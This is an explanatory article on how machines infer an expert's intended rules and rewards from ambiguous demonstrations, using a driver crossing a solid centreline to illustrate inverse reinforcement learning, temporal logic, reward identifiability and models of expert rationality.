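# Inferring which rules an expert intends from ambiguous demonstrations

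## What a learner sees in a demonstration and what it has to infer

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning and robotics in which a machine learns a task by observing someone who already performs it well. Engineers use it when they can perform the task, or can find someone who can, but cannot specify exactly what doing it well involves. Researchers call the person the demonstrator or the expert, and the machine the learner. The learner sees what the expert does and must infer the goals and rules behind it, but the same behaviour usually fits more than one set of goals and rules. This ambiguity is a problem even when experts follow the rules, and it gets worse when an expert deliberately breaks one and no harm results.

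A driver on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic comes up behind a stopped vehicle. The centreline is solid, so drivers may not cross it to pass. The driver waits for a gap, crosses the line, passes the vehicle and returns to the lane. Nobody has to brake. The case comes from *Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications*, a 2019 workshop poster abstract by MIT roboticists Ankit Shah and Julie Shah, which links it to learning from demonstrations. A machine that watched all of this could conclude that solid lines mean nothing, that crossing one is bad but waiting is worse, that the rule has an exception for obstructions, or that the driver made a mistake, because the recording is compatible with each of these.

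### The driver as a decision process

Most work in the field describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, by Shah, Li and Shah (2019), defines an MDP in the usual way, as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R.

A state is everything about one moment that affects what happens next. Here, it includes the positions and speeds of the driver's car, the stopped vehicle and the nearest oncoming car, and whether the line is solid or broken. An action is what the driver does at that moment, such as steering left by a few degrees or holding the brake. The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. If the driver pulls out with an oncoming car 200 metres away, T gives the probability that the other car keeps its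 speed and the probability that it slows. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

The reward function R gives each state (or, in some versions, each action) a number, and better driving earns a higher total. Suppose a driver loses 1 point for every second of delay, 20 points for passing over a solid line and 10,000 for a collision. Behind a broken-down lorry that will stay there for ten minutes, the driver would lose 600 points by waiting and about 20 by crossing the line when the road is empty, so the driver should cross. Behind a bus that will move off in fifteen seconds, waiting loses only 15 points, so the driver should wait. If an oncoming car makes the chance of a collision one in ten, crossing loses 1,020 points on average, so the driver should wait even behind the lorry.

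A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns each action a probability in every state, including states the driver has never been in. A demonstration is only a recorded sequence of states, and often of actions, from one stretch of driving. A roadside camera, for example, would record the states but not the steering angle. No sensor can record the reward function, which is the part of the MDP that the learner most needs.

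### Copying the driver and explaining the driver

The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, ignores the driver's reasons. Engineers treat the demonstrations as pairs of states and actions and train a policy to predict the action from the state. For the driver on the two-lane road, the policy gives a high probability to steering out when there is a stopped vehicle ahead, a solid line to the side and an empty lane beyond the line. The line is just another input to the policy, like the width of the road, and nothing in the policy marks it as a rule.

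Cloning works best close to the recorded states. ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s, was trained on human driving to steer a van. Its builders noticed early that human drivers stay near the middle of their path, so the recordings had no examples the network could use to get back after drifting.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same recordings and looks for a reward function that would explain them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A learner that takes "optimal" literally assumes that the driver made no mistakes.

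Driving has been a stock example since the early papers. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), point out how hard it is to write down exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, puts the difficulty concretely: someone would have to settle how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features,

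R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s),

where each feature f measures something about the state, such as speed, distance to the car ahead or whether a wheel is over the line. The learner's job is then to find the weights. For the driver who crossed, it would return a negative weight on being over a solid line, and a penalty for delay large enough to outweigh it behind a stopped vehicle. Many different sets of weights would do, since the crossing shows which penalty was larger and leaves their sizes open.

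Ng and Russell preferred inferring a reward function to inferring a policy because they regarded the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a policy learned in a small car may pull out into gaps that are too short for a loaded van. Someone who has the reward function can put the van's acceleration into the transition model T and compute a new policy without changing the penalties for delay and collision.

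A learner can also look for rules in a stricter sense. A specification is a statement that a whole execution of the task either satisfies or violates, such as "the car reaches its destination and never hits anything". A constraint is a prohibition. Acceptable behaviour never breaks a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one at a penalty. A learner might infer a prohibition on pulling out when an oncoming car is near after watching many drivers who never do so. But if it assumes that experts respect every hard constraint, it has to rule out "never cross a solid line" after a single recording of the driver who crossed one.

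### Rules in temporal logic

Researchers often write machine-checkable specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced. LTL formulas use propositions that are true or false at each moment, such as *collision*, *arrived*, *clear* (the oncoming lane is empty) and *cross* (the car is crossing the solid line). The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then") combine these propositions into statements, and temporal operators specify when the statements must hold.

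G means "always", so the formula G ¬*collision* is true of a trip if no collision occurs during it, and a single collision makes it false. F means "eventually". F *arrived* is true if the car reaches its destination at some point, so we can't call it false until the recording of the trip ends.

U means "until" and takes two statements. ¬*cross* U *clear* is true if the oncoming lane eventually clears and the car stays on its side at least until then. If the lane never clears, a driver who waits behind the lorry still violates the formula. After the lane first clears, the formula places no further condition on the driver, who could watch the gap close again and then pull out. Forbidding that requires an "always" formula as well, G(¬*clear* → ¬*cross*).

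"Until" (U) is the natural way to express order. The poster *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019) uses it to require visits to three waypoints in sequence: reach the third eventually, but avoid it until the second has been reached, and avoid the second until the first has been reached. In driving, ¬*cross* U *signalled* forbids crossing before the indicator has come on. A reward that depends only on the present state cannot express this rule, because the indicator may already be off again when the car crosses. Engineers would have to add a memory of past signals to the state.

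The centreline rule looks short. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) includes "do not cross a solid center line" among the rules for an autonomous vehicle, and in simplified form this is G ¬*cross*. The paper attaches propositions to pairs of successive states because a crossing is a move from one lane to the other, which a single state can't show.

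For exceptions there is a standard pattern. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, write each German traffic rule that they study as G(premise → conclusion), where the premise describes when the rule applies and the conclusion describes what the driver must then do. They find the exceptions in the legal text, negate them and add them to the premise. Treated this way, a centreline rule with an exception for obstructions becomes

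G((*solid* ∧ ¬(*obstruction* ∧ *clear*)) → ¬*cross*).

In the same few seconds, the driver behind the stopped vehicle violates G ¬*cross* but satisfies this longer formula, so whether the driver broke the rule depends on which formula is the rule.

### The written rule, the followed rule and the intended rule

The learner can sometimes look the rule up, but the answer varies by place. Under rule 129 in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, British drivers must not cross a double white line when the nearer line is solid, except for access to premises or a side road. They may also cross it if necessary, when the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. So in Britain the driver in the example has broken no rule.

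The answer also depends on the date. Until April 2023, the law in Massachusetts, where MIT is located, required drivers who could not safely overtake a bicycle or other vehicle within their lane to use an adjacent lane when safe, or to wait. It did not mention the centreline. *New Traffic and Motor Vehicle Laws*, a legal update on the state's website, reproduces the replacement text, which adds the words "crossing the centerline if necessary". Recordings of a driver passing a cyclist in Massachusetts in 2019 and in 2024 could therefore match frame for frame, even though different laws applied.

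Written rules are also vaguer than formulas. Esterle and colleagues found that German traffic rules allow drivers to leave the right-hand lane when traffic density justifies it, but give no density figure that an autonomous vehicle could use. A driver who overtakes must be going "substantially" faster than the other vehicle, and courts had to set the margin for trucks at 10 km/h. In one case, the rule giving motorway traffic the right of way contradicts the rule for merging in turn.

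The rule that the expert follows is the regularity that actually governs their driving, and it may be looser or stricter than the written rule. One driver crosses solid lines whenever they can see far enough ahead, whether or not a lorry is in the way. Another stays behind a cyclist for a mile even though the law allows passing. Demonstrations are primarily evidence about this rule, and a learner can narrow it down with enough of them in sufficiently varied situations.

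An expert may also want the learner to follow a different rule from their own. A driving instructor may cross the line to get round a lorry but want a pupil in the same spot to stop and wait, because the pupil judges gaps badly. Conversely, an expert with poor eyesight may wait where they would be happy for a car with better sensors to go. In both cases, a learner that reproduced the expert's own rule perfectly would do the wrong thing.

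Engineers can avoid the need to infer the intended rules by specifying them by hand. Reyes Castro and colleagues gave their planner a set of rules and their order of priority. Their car must always avoid obstacles, but it may leave the right lane to reach its goal when that lane is blocked. A learner that has only recordings has to infer both the rules and their priorities.

### Situations that nobody demonstrated

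As long as the learner meets only broken-down vehicles on clear roads, three of the four accounts lead it to cross, and an observer could not tell from its driving which of the three it had adopted. Only a learner that interpreted the crossing as a slip will keep to the plain prohibition and wait.

Suppose the learner comes up behind a farm tractor doing 15 mph, with a solid line and an empty oncoming lane, and that no expert ever drove behind a tractor. What a cloned policy does depends on whether the trained model happens to treat a slow tractor more like a parked lorry or more like ordinary traffic, which nobody chose. A learner with the invented reward function from earlier will pass, because two miles take eight minutes at 15 mph and three at 40 mph, and the penalty for 300 seconds of delay is far larger than the 20 points for crossing the line. A learner that inferred an exception for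 stopped vehicles will stay behind the tractor, while one that concluded that solid lines mean nothing will pass it and everything else.

The written rules also differ between Britain and Massachusetts. In Britain, tractors are not on the list of exceptions, and this one, at 15 mph, would be too fast for the exceptions that cover moving traffic. In Massachusetts, the tractor's driver counts as a "vulnerable user", and a motorist who cannot pass safely within the lane should cross the centreline if necessary, once it is safe.

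Posted rules have to give way often enough to cause trouble for cars already in service. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its vehicles over how they handled closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to follow an officer's directions instead of the posted rules.

A learner can keep more than one interpretation of a demonstration. Shah, Li and Shah describe a robot that watches someone set a table and sees the dishes go down before the cutlery. The order could be a convention or a coincidence, and they argue that an ideal learner would consider both possibilities while it works. They represent this as a belief over specifications, a probability distribution over a finite set of LTL formulas. For the centreline, such a belief might put 0.7 on the rule with an exception for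 obstructions and 0.3 on the plain prohibition. The car behind the next stopped vehicle still has to either cross or wait, and crossing would violate the plain prohibition. The first question on Shah and Shah's poster is what it means to satisfy such a belief, and they offer four answers.

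## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

The learner's belief should include the interpretations that the recordings don't rule out. Infinitely many reward functions fit the recordings, even if the expert never makes a mistake and the learner knows what the expert would do in every situation. Much of this ambiguity is harmless, but the rest can go unnoticed until the learner drives somewhere new.

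### The condition for an optimal expert

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterise all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. They assume that the learner knows the transition function and that the reward depends only on the state. They also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step the expert has to wait for it. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 100 steps counts as about 0.37 now.

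Let P₁ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert acts as usual, and let Pₐ be the same matrix for some other action a. The value V of a state is the total discounted reward the expert can expect from there on. It equals the current reward R plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by γ, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

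The expert is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to states of higher value. The reward for the present state plays no part in this comparison because the expert collects it whatever happens next. As Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives, P₁V must therefore be at least as large as PₐV in every state and for every action a. Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

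(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

If every state has the same reward c, then every state has the value c/(1 − γ), no action leads to a better state than any other, and the left-hand side is zero. The condition then holds for any policy, so any recording of a driver is consistent with the driver being indifferent to everything, including collisions. The condition also doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, since 2R satisfies it whenever R does. The sum of any two solutions is also a solution.

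Even without such degenerate cases, many reward functions can satisfy the condition. For example, a driver is on an open road with a solid centreline and nothing to pass, and the road is divided into short stretches. On each stretch, the car is either in its own lane or over the line, and the driver chooses where to be on the next one. Each stretch over the line loses 0.1 points for the time swerving takes, plus a crossing penalty p. The driver always stays in lane.

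The driver has the same choices ahead from both positions, so being in lane is worth p + 0.1 more than being over the line, and Ng and Russell's condition reduces to p + 0.1 ≥ 0. Penalties of p = 0, 5 and 500 all satisfy it. The best driving is the same under all three, so more film from the same road would not distinguish them. A bonus of up to 0.1 points for crossing would also fit.

### Rewards that cancel over a trip

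A second source of ambiguity emerged from work on helping machines learn faster. Engineers often add extra rewards for this purpose, but the additions sometimes change which behaviour is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a kind of addition that leaves the best behaviour unchanged, now known as potential shaping. It adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a next state s′, where φ can be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential.

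Over a whole trip through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The term γφ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γφ(s₁) in the second, γ²φ(s₂) in the second cancels with −γ²φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After N steps only γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀) remains, and γᴺφ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows if the potentials are bounded. The driver cannot change the starting state s₀, so every plan's total changes by the same amount, −φ(s₀), and the best plan is still the best.

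On the open road, let φ be 10 over the line and 0 in lane, with γ = 0.99. Shaping then adds 9.9 points for pulling out, subtracts 0.1 for each further stretch over the line, and subtracts 10 for returning. Once discounted, these amounts add up to zero by the time the car is back in lane. Someone who read the shaped reward function would think the driver enjoys pulling out over solid lines, although the same driving is optimal as before.

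The matching deduction is essential. If engineers gave 5 points for every return to the correct lane and deducted nothing for leaving it, the best plan would be to weave in and out all day. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to such additions. They also proved a converse result. Unless the engineers know more about where they will use the reward, any change other than potential shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a bad policy look optimal in some environment.

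The crossing penalties of 0, 5 and 500 fit the same recordings only because the driver has no reason to cross on the open road. They do not differ by potential shaping, because the driver gets no reward that offsets the larger penalty.

### Experts who sometimes choose the worse option

A perfectly optimal driver shows which option is better but never by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert whose choices do show the margin. Besides the ordinary reward, this expert gets a bonus of λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy for such an expert is

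π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing optimally from there. The expert takes every action sometimes and the better ones more often.

With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the three penalties would produce quite different behaviour on the open road. A driver with no crossing penalty would be over the line on nearly half of all stretches, because swerving loses only 0.1 points. With a penalty of 5, the driver would be over the line on about six stretches in a thousand, and with a penalty of 500, almost never. The learner has to know λ to infer the penalty from these frequencies, since multiplying λ and all the rewards by ten leaves every frequency unchanged. The inference also depends on the model of the expert, and real drivers may not err in this way.

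Even this helpful expert doesn't reveal the whole reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a given policy π and any function v of the state, exactly one reward function makes π optimal and v its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The recordings fix the first term and leave v entirely free. Replacing one v by another amounts to potential shaping, averaged over the next states.

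Counting the unknowns also shows that the same behaviour fits many reward functions. The open road has two positions with two choices in each, so there are four unknown rewards. The frequencies of the two choices in each position add up to one, so the learner observes only two independent numbers, which leaves two degrees of freedom in the rewards. For example, a driver who rarely strays over the line may dislike being over it, or may dislike each decision to drive there without minding being there.

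Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can resolve this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that the learner can then recover the reward from a single environment, up to an added constant, if the actions differ enough in where they lead. Specifically, any function of the state whose expected value at the next step is the same under every action must be constant. The open road meets this condition because one action leads into the lane and the other over the line. But the assumption can be false, and for some policies no state-only reward exists.

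Cao and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, but speeds and steering angles vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They prove that two reward functions lead to the same distribution of trips if and only if they differ by potential shaping, ignoring differences in situations that occur with probability zero.

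Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider rewards that are weighted sums of features. Suppose one feature counts the times a car pulls out of its lane, another counts the times it returns, and every trip starts and ends in that lane. The two counts are then always equal, so the recordings determine only the sum of the two weights. For the combinations of weights that behaviour determines, they show that the squared error of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trips. More trips of the same sort don't improve the estimates of the other combinations.

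### When the ambiguity does harm

A learner rarely needs the expert's exact reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether what it has is enough. Let f(R) be the data that an expert with reward R would produce, given unlimited recording time, and let g(R) be what the engineers want to compute from the reward, such as a policy for a certain road. The ambiguity is harmless if

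f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all pairs of reward functions. Further processing cannot repair a failure. If the data are too ambiguous for some use, then so is anything that a learner computes from them, including a perfect clone of the driver's policy.

For a car that will only ever drive on the open road, it doesn't matter whether the learner infers a penalty of 0, 5 or 500 for crossing the line. It does matter behind the fifteen-second bus from the earlier example. If each second of delay again loses one point and passing takes one stretch over the line, a learner with a penalty of 0 or 5 passes the bus, while one with a penalty of 500 waits. Behind the ten-minute lorry, all three pass, because waiting would lose 600 points.

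Economists have the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields, and two of its examples differ in how much the inferred reward has to get right. Barnes and colleagues learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips to recommend better routes, so any reward function that ranks the routes correctly is good enough. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences to predict how they would respond to a lower tax on new cars. Denmark's tax had long been among the highest in the world and had varied little, so past purchases didn't show how owners would respond to a lower one. Two sets of preferences could have matched all of those purchases and still led to opposite advice.

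Potential shaping can also cause harm. The sum telescopes only if the planner uses the same γ as the shaping term. Suppose a learner returns the shaped reward from the open road, with φ equal to 10 over the line and no crossing penalty. Engineers then plan with γ = 0.9 to save computation. Pulling out still earns 9.9 points at once, but later deductions count for much less, so a car that pulls out and stays on the wrong side of the road ends up 8.1 points ahead of one that keeps to its lane. A similar problem arises if the learner averages the shaping term over the next states of a small car and engineers then use the resulting reward in a loaded van.

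### Experts in more than one environment

The obvious remedy is to watch the expert under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough. They consider two entropy-regularised experts with the same reward function but different discount factors, γ and γ̃, or different transition functions, T and T̃. Take any two functions of the state, w and w̃, for which

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

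in every state s and for every action a. If this equation forces at least one of the two functions to be constant, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing. At most one reward function, up to an added constant, then fits both experts. Each side of the equation is a change that one expert's behaviour cannot reveal, so the condition excludes any non-trivial change that would escape notice in both places.

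On the open road, two different discount factors are enough. We write d for the difference between w over the line and w in lane, and d̃ for the same difference in w̃. Comparing the equation across the two positions gives d = d̃, and comparing it across the two choices gives γd = γ̃d̃. If γ and γ̃ differ, both d and d̃ must be zero. But a hundred roads with the same transitions and the same discount factor count as one environment.

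In practice, it is hard to find two experts who share a reward function. An ambulance driver and a tourist discount the future differently, but they probably also disagree about how bad a delay is. It is better to compare the same driver in a small car and then in a loaded van. The two environments also need to differ substantially, because nearly identical environments can satisfy the condition and still turn small errors in the measured frequencies into large errors in the inferred reward.

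Economists often have data from only one environment, so they add an assumption to compensate. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that entropy-regularised IRL and a standard economic model of repeated choices are the same model. Kang then discusses the economists' assumption, which is that the reward of one action, the anchor action, is known in every state. This gives one equation per state, just enough to determine v.

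The accuracy of the inferred rewards depends on the anchor, the reward the learner assumes in advance. Suppose the learner sets the reward for staying in lane to 0 everywhere. That is reasonable on an open road, but behind a stopped lorry the reward should be negative because staying in lane delays the driver. When the driver pulls out to pass, the learner would mistake a dislike of waiting for a preference for driving on the other side of the road.

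### Learning from a series of tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) presents a procedure that uses several environments and comes with a guarantee. A person has an unknown reward θ that stays the same across tasks, and each task adds a known reward. In the paper's driving example, θ represents the general principles of good driving, including courtesy, and the task may reward the car for parallel parking. A car that knew only the task reward might park neatly but block in the cars next to it.

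Amin and colleagues call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they recommend the same behaviour in every possible task. They prove that rewards that depend only on the state are equivalent exactly when they differ by a constant. Doubling θ can change the recommended behaviour because the task rewards do not double with it. For example, a driver who would cross for a task reward of 7 when the crossing penalty is 5 will not do so when the penalty doubles to 10.

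If the learner may choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In each state, the person can either stay or leave for a reference state worth 0, and the learner sets a task reward for staying. If the person stays, θ plus the task reward is at least 0 in that state, and if the person leaves, it is at most 0. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values in every state at once. If the values start between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow each to a range about 0.002 wide. Reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many states there are.

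A learner on real roads can't choose its tasks, so Amin and colleagues also let an adversary pick them. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every θ still possible, and acts as if the true θ were at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner then switches to the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

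This limits the number of mistakes to 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε), where d is the number of unknown components of θ. The bound grows roughly with d². Amin and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, any algorithm must make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

For ten unknown weights and an ε of 0.01, the formula allows about 1,570 mistakes, which would be tolerable in a simulator but not in traffic. The learner can also make few mistakes without ever learning θ. If the same task keeps coming back, it copies the first demonstration and makes no more mistakes. The remaining ambiguity about θ is harmless until the learner meets an unfamiliar task.

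### Keeping every candidate or choosing one

A learner that cannot remove the ambiguity can instead return every reward function that explains the behaviour, a set called the feasible reward set. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025), recent research has moved towards this approach. For an optimal expert, the set consists of all solutions to Ng and Russell's inequalities. For the driver on the open road, the learner would return "any penalty from −0.1 upwards" instead of a single number. Each new environment adds inequalities, which can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

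To apply the inequalities, the learner must know where the actions the expert did not take would have led. *Offline Inverse RL* addresses learners that have only a fixed collection of recordings. Computing the full set of compatible rewards is unrealistic for them unless the data cover every situation. If no recorded driver ever pulled out to pass a tractor, the learner may not know whether pulling out leads past the tractor or into a ditch, and so cannot tell which rewards are compatible with staying behind it.

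The car must still choose how to act in a new environment, where the rewards in the set may lead to different policies. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli propose using a centroid, a kind of average reward. But an average needs a bounded set, and the open road puts no upper limit on the crossing penalty. If the engineer caps the penalty at 20, the average is about 10 and the car passes a bus that would delay it by fifteen seconds, but if the cap is 500, the average is about 250 and the car waits.

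The alternative is to pick one candidate by assuming something about what rewards usually look like. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which departing from the expert's policy loses as much reward as possible. They also penalised the total size of the rewards, which, according to The Gradient, favours rewards that are zero in most states. On the open road, both quantities grow in proportion to the rewards. Depending on how heavily the engineer penalises size, the learner therefore infers either the largest difference in reward between the two positions that the engineer permits or no difference at all. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) combines a similar size penalty with a support vector machine, a method that separates alternatives by a margin. Requiring a margin excludes the constant reward, but the engineer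 still sets the scale.

Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time and assume that they change rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the recording, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain it, and they prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. If a driver passes an obstruction in the morning and waits behind another in the evening, the algorithm chooses a single reward that explains both decisions, if there is one, over a reward that changed in between. This is sensible unless the driver's reward did change. They also consider a second assumption, that a few features are enough to describe the reward at all times.

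A learner that prefers as few non-zero weights as possible can miss prohibitions. On the open road, the 0.1 points lost by swerving already explain why the driver stays in lane, so the learner will give the solid line a weight of zero and cross it when it first meets a bus. But a rule can have no visible effect simply because the experts never had a reason to break it.

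## How assumptions about the demonstrator change the inferred goal

A driver behind a broken-down lorry has a reason to cross the solid line, so a crossing there is evidence about the rule. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably drivers act on their preferences. If the driver never makes mistakes, one crossing rules out every reward function under which waiting was better, but it rules out hardly anything if the driver makes mistakes all the time.

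A learner therefore needs a behavioural model, which predicts how someone with a given reward function will behave. IRL uses this model in reverse, to infer the reward function from observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that building a complete model would require solving many of the main problems of psychology and decision science. Most IRL algorithms instead use a simple formula that assumes the demonstrator is nearly optimal.

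### The rationality parameter

The usual formula is the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(a|s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the expert picks the better option. At β = 0 the expert picks at random, and as β grows the choices approach optimality. For the entropy-regularised expert of the previous section, 1/λ plays the same role, although that expert's Q also includes the entropy bonuses from later choices.

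Suppose a strict rule makes crossing worse than waiting by 4 units of reward. The probability that the driver crosses anyway is 1/(1 + exp(4β)), which is 0.018 if β is 1 and 0.27 if β is 0.25.

Bayes' rule turns such probabilities into a belief about rewards. For a demonstration D,

P(R|D) = P(D|R)P(R) / Σ P(D|R′)P(R′),

where P(R) is the learner's belief before watching, P(D|R) is the product of the probabilities of the expert's actions, and the sum runs over the candidate reward functions. Say the only rival to the strict rule is a rule with an exception for obstructions, which makes crossing better than waiting by 4 units. The learner starts with a belief of 0.9 in the strict rule because that is what the driver's handbook contains. After one crossing, the belief falls to 0.14 if the learner assumes that β is 1, but only to 0.77 if it assumes 0.25. The same act comes close to refuting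 the rule in one case and passes as noise in the other. With β at 0.25, it would take four crossings in a row to bring the belief down to 0.14.

As with λ, engineers can't determine β from recordings alone. They can estimate it from choices whose rewards they already know, such as choices between cash prizes, but people may be less careful when driving than when making those choices.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the same exponential form to whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward. The method gets its name because the same formula can be derived by choosing the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that spreads probability most evenly, from all the distributions over trajectories that match the average features of the demonstrations.

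Because the formula compares trajectories instead of single actions, the probability of a behaviour depends on how many ways there are to do it. If the driver could pull out at any of three places, each 4 units worse than waiting, the total probability of crossing is about 0.05, compared with 0.018 if there were only one place. A learner that overlooks two of the three places will treat a crossing as stronger evidence against the strict rule than it is. The formula is exact only if actions fully determine what happens next. When chance also plays a part, researchers instead use the entropy-regularised expert, which they call maximum causal entropy.

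### Goals and failures of rationality

A learner could try to infer the expert's faults together with the expert's goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that a learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. They assume the learner knows the person's policy π exactly in every situation, so further observation cannot help. The learner then has to find the pair (p, R) that produces π.

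Far too many pairs of planner and reward function produce the demonstrator's policy π for us to infer the goal from π alone. Any reward function can produce π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. A driver who carefully avoids collisions could therefore have any goal, including colliding.

Occam's razor, the standard remedy for having too many explanations, favours the simplest, but it does not reliably rule out absurd ones here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding one short instruction, "apply p to R", turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Some absurd pairs are barely more complicated than π. In one, the driver wants nothing and the planner returns π regardless. In another, the driver earns a point for every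 action that π prescribes, and the planner always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. A driver who loses a point for each of those actions, and always does the worst thing available, fits equally well.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't even determine whether the driver likes or dislikes collisions. In the sensible explanation, the driver dislikes delay, dislikes collisions far more, and plans well. Another explanation reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner seek the lowest total instead of the highest. The two reversals cancel out, so the driving is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

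The weakest step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their conjecture that the sensible account is much more complicated than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account has to specify each of a person's biases exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is less convincing for driving, because "wants to arrive, avoids collisions and mostly picks the better option" is a short description. But the reversed driver, who has the opposite goals and mostly picks the worse option, can be described just as briefly, so Occam's razor doesn't rule out the reversed driver even if the conjecture is false.

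Watching the expert in more environments reduced the ambiguity in the previous section, but it does not reduce the ambiguity here, which can lead to large losses. For any policy the learner adopts, there is a reward function compatible with everything it saw under which that policy's loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

People still work out each other's goals every day, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions: beliefs, which no observation can supply, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for a learner to infer the rest. Even a modest assumption, that drivers choose the better option more often than the worse one, lets the learner rule out the driver who wants nothing and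 both drivers who aim for the worst. The learner cannot rule out the driver who earns a point for every action in π, because following π is optimal for that driver. This leaves the ordinary reward ambiguity described in the previous section.

Looking inside the expert might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that very probably beats his. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, perhaps because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is low. But the engineer would still have to assume that a variable labelled as the chance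 of winning really represents that.

### How wrong the behavioural model can be

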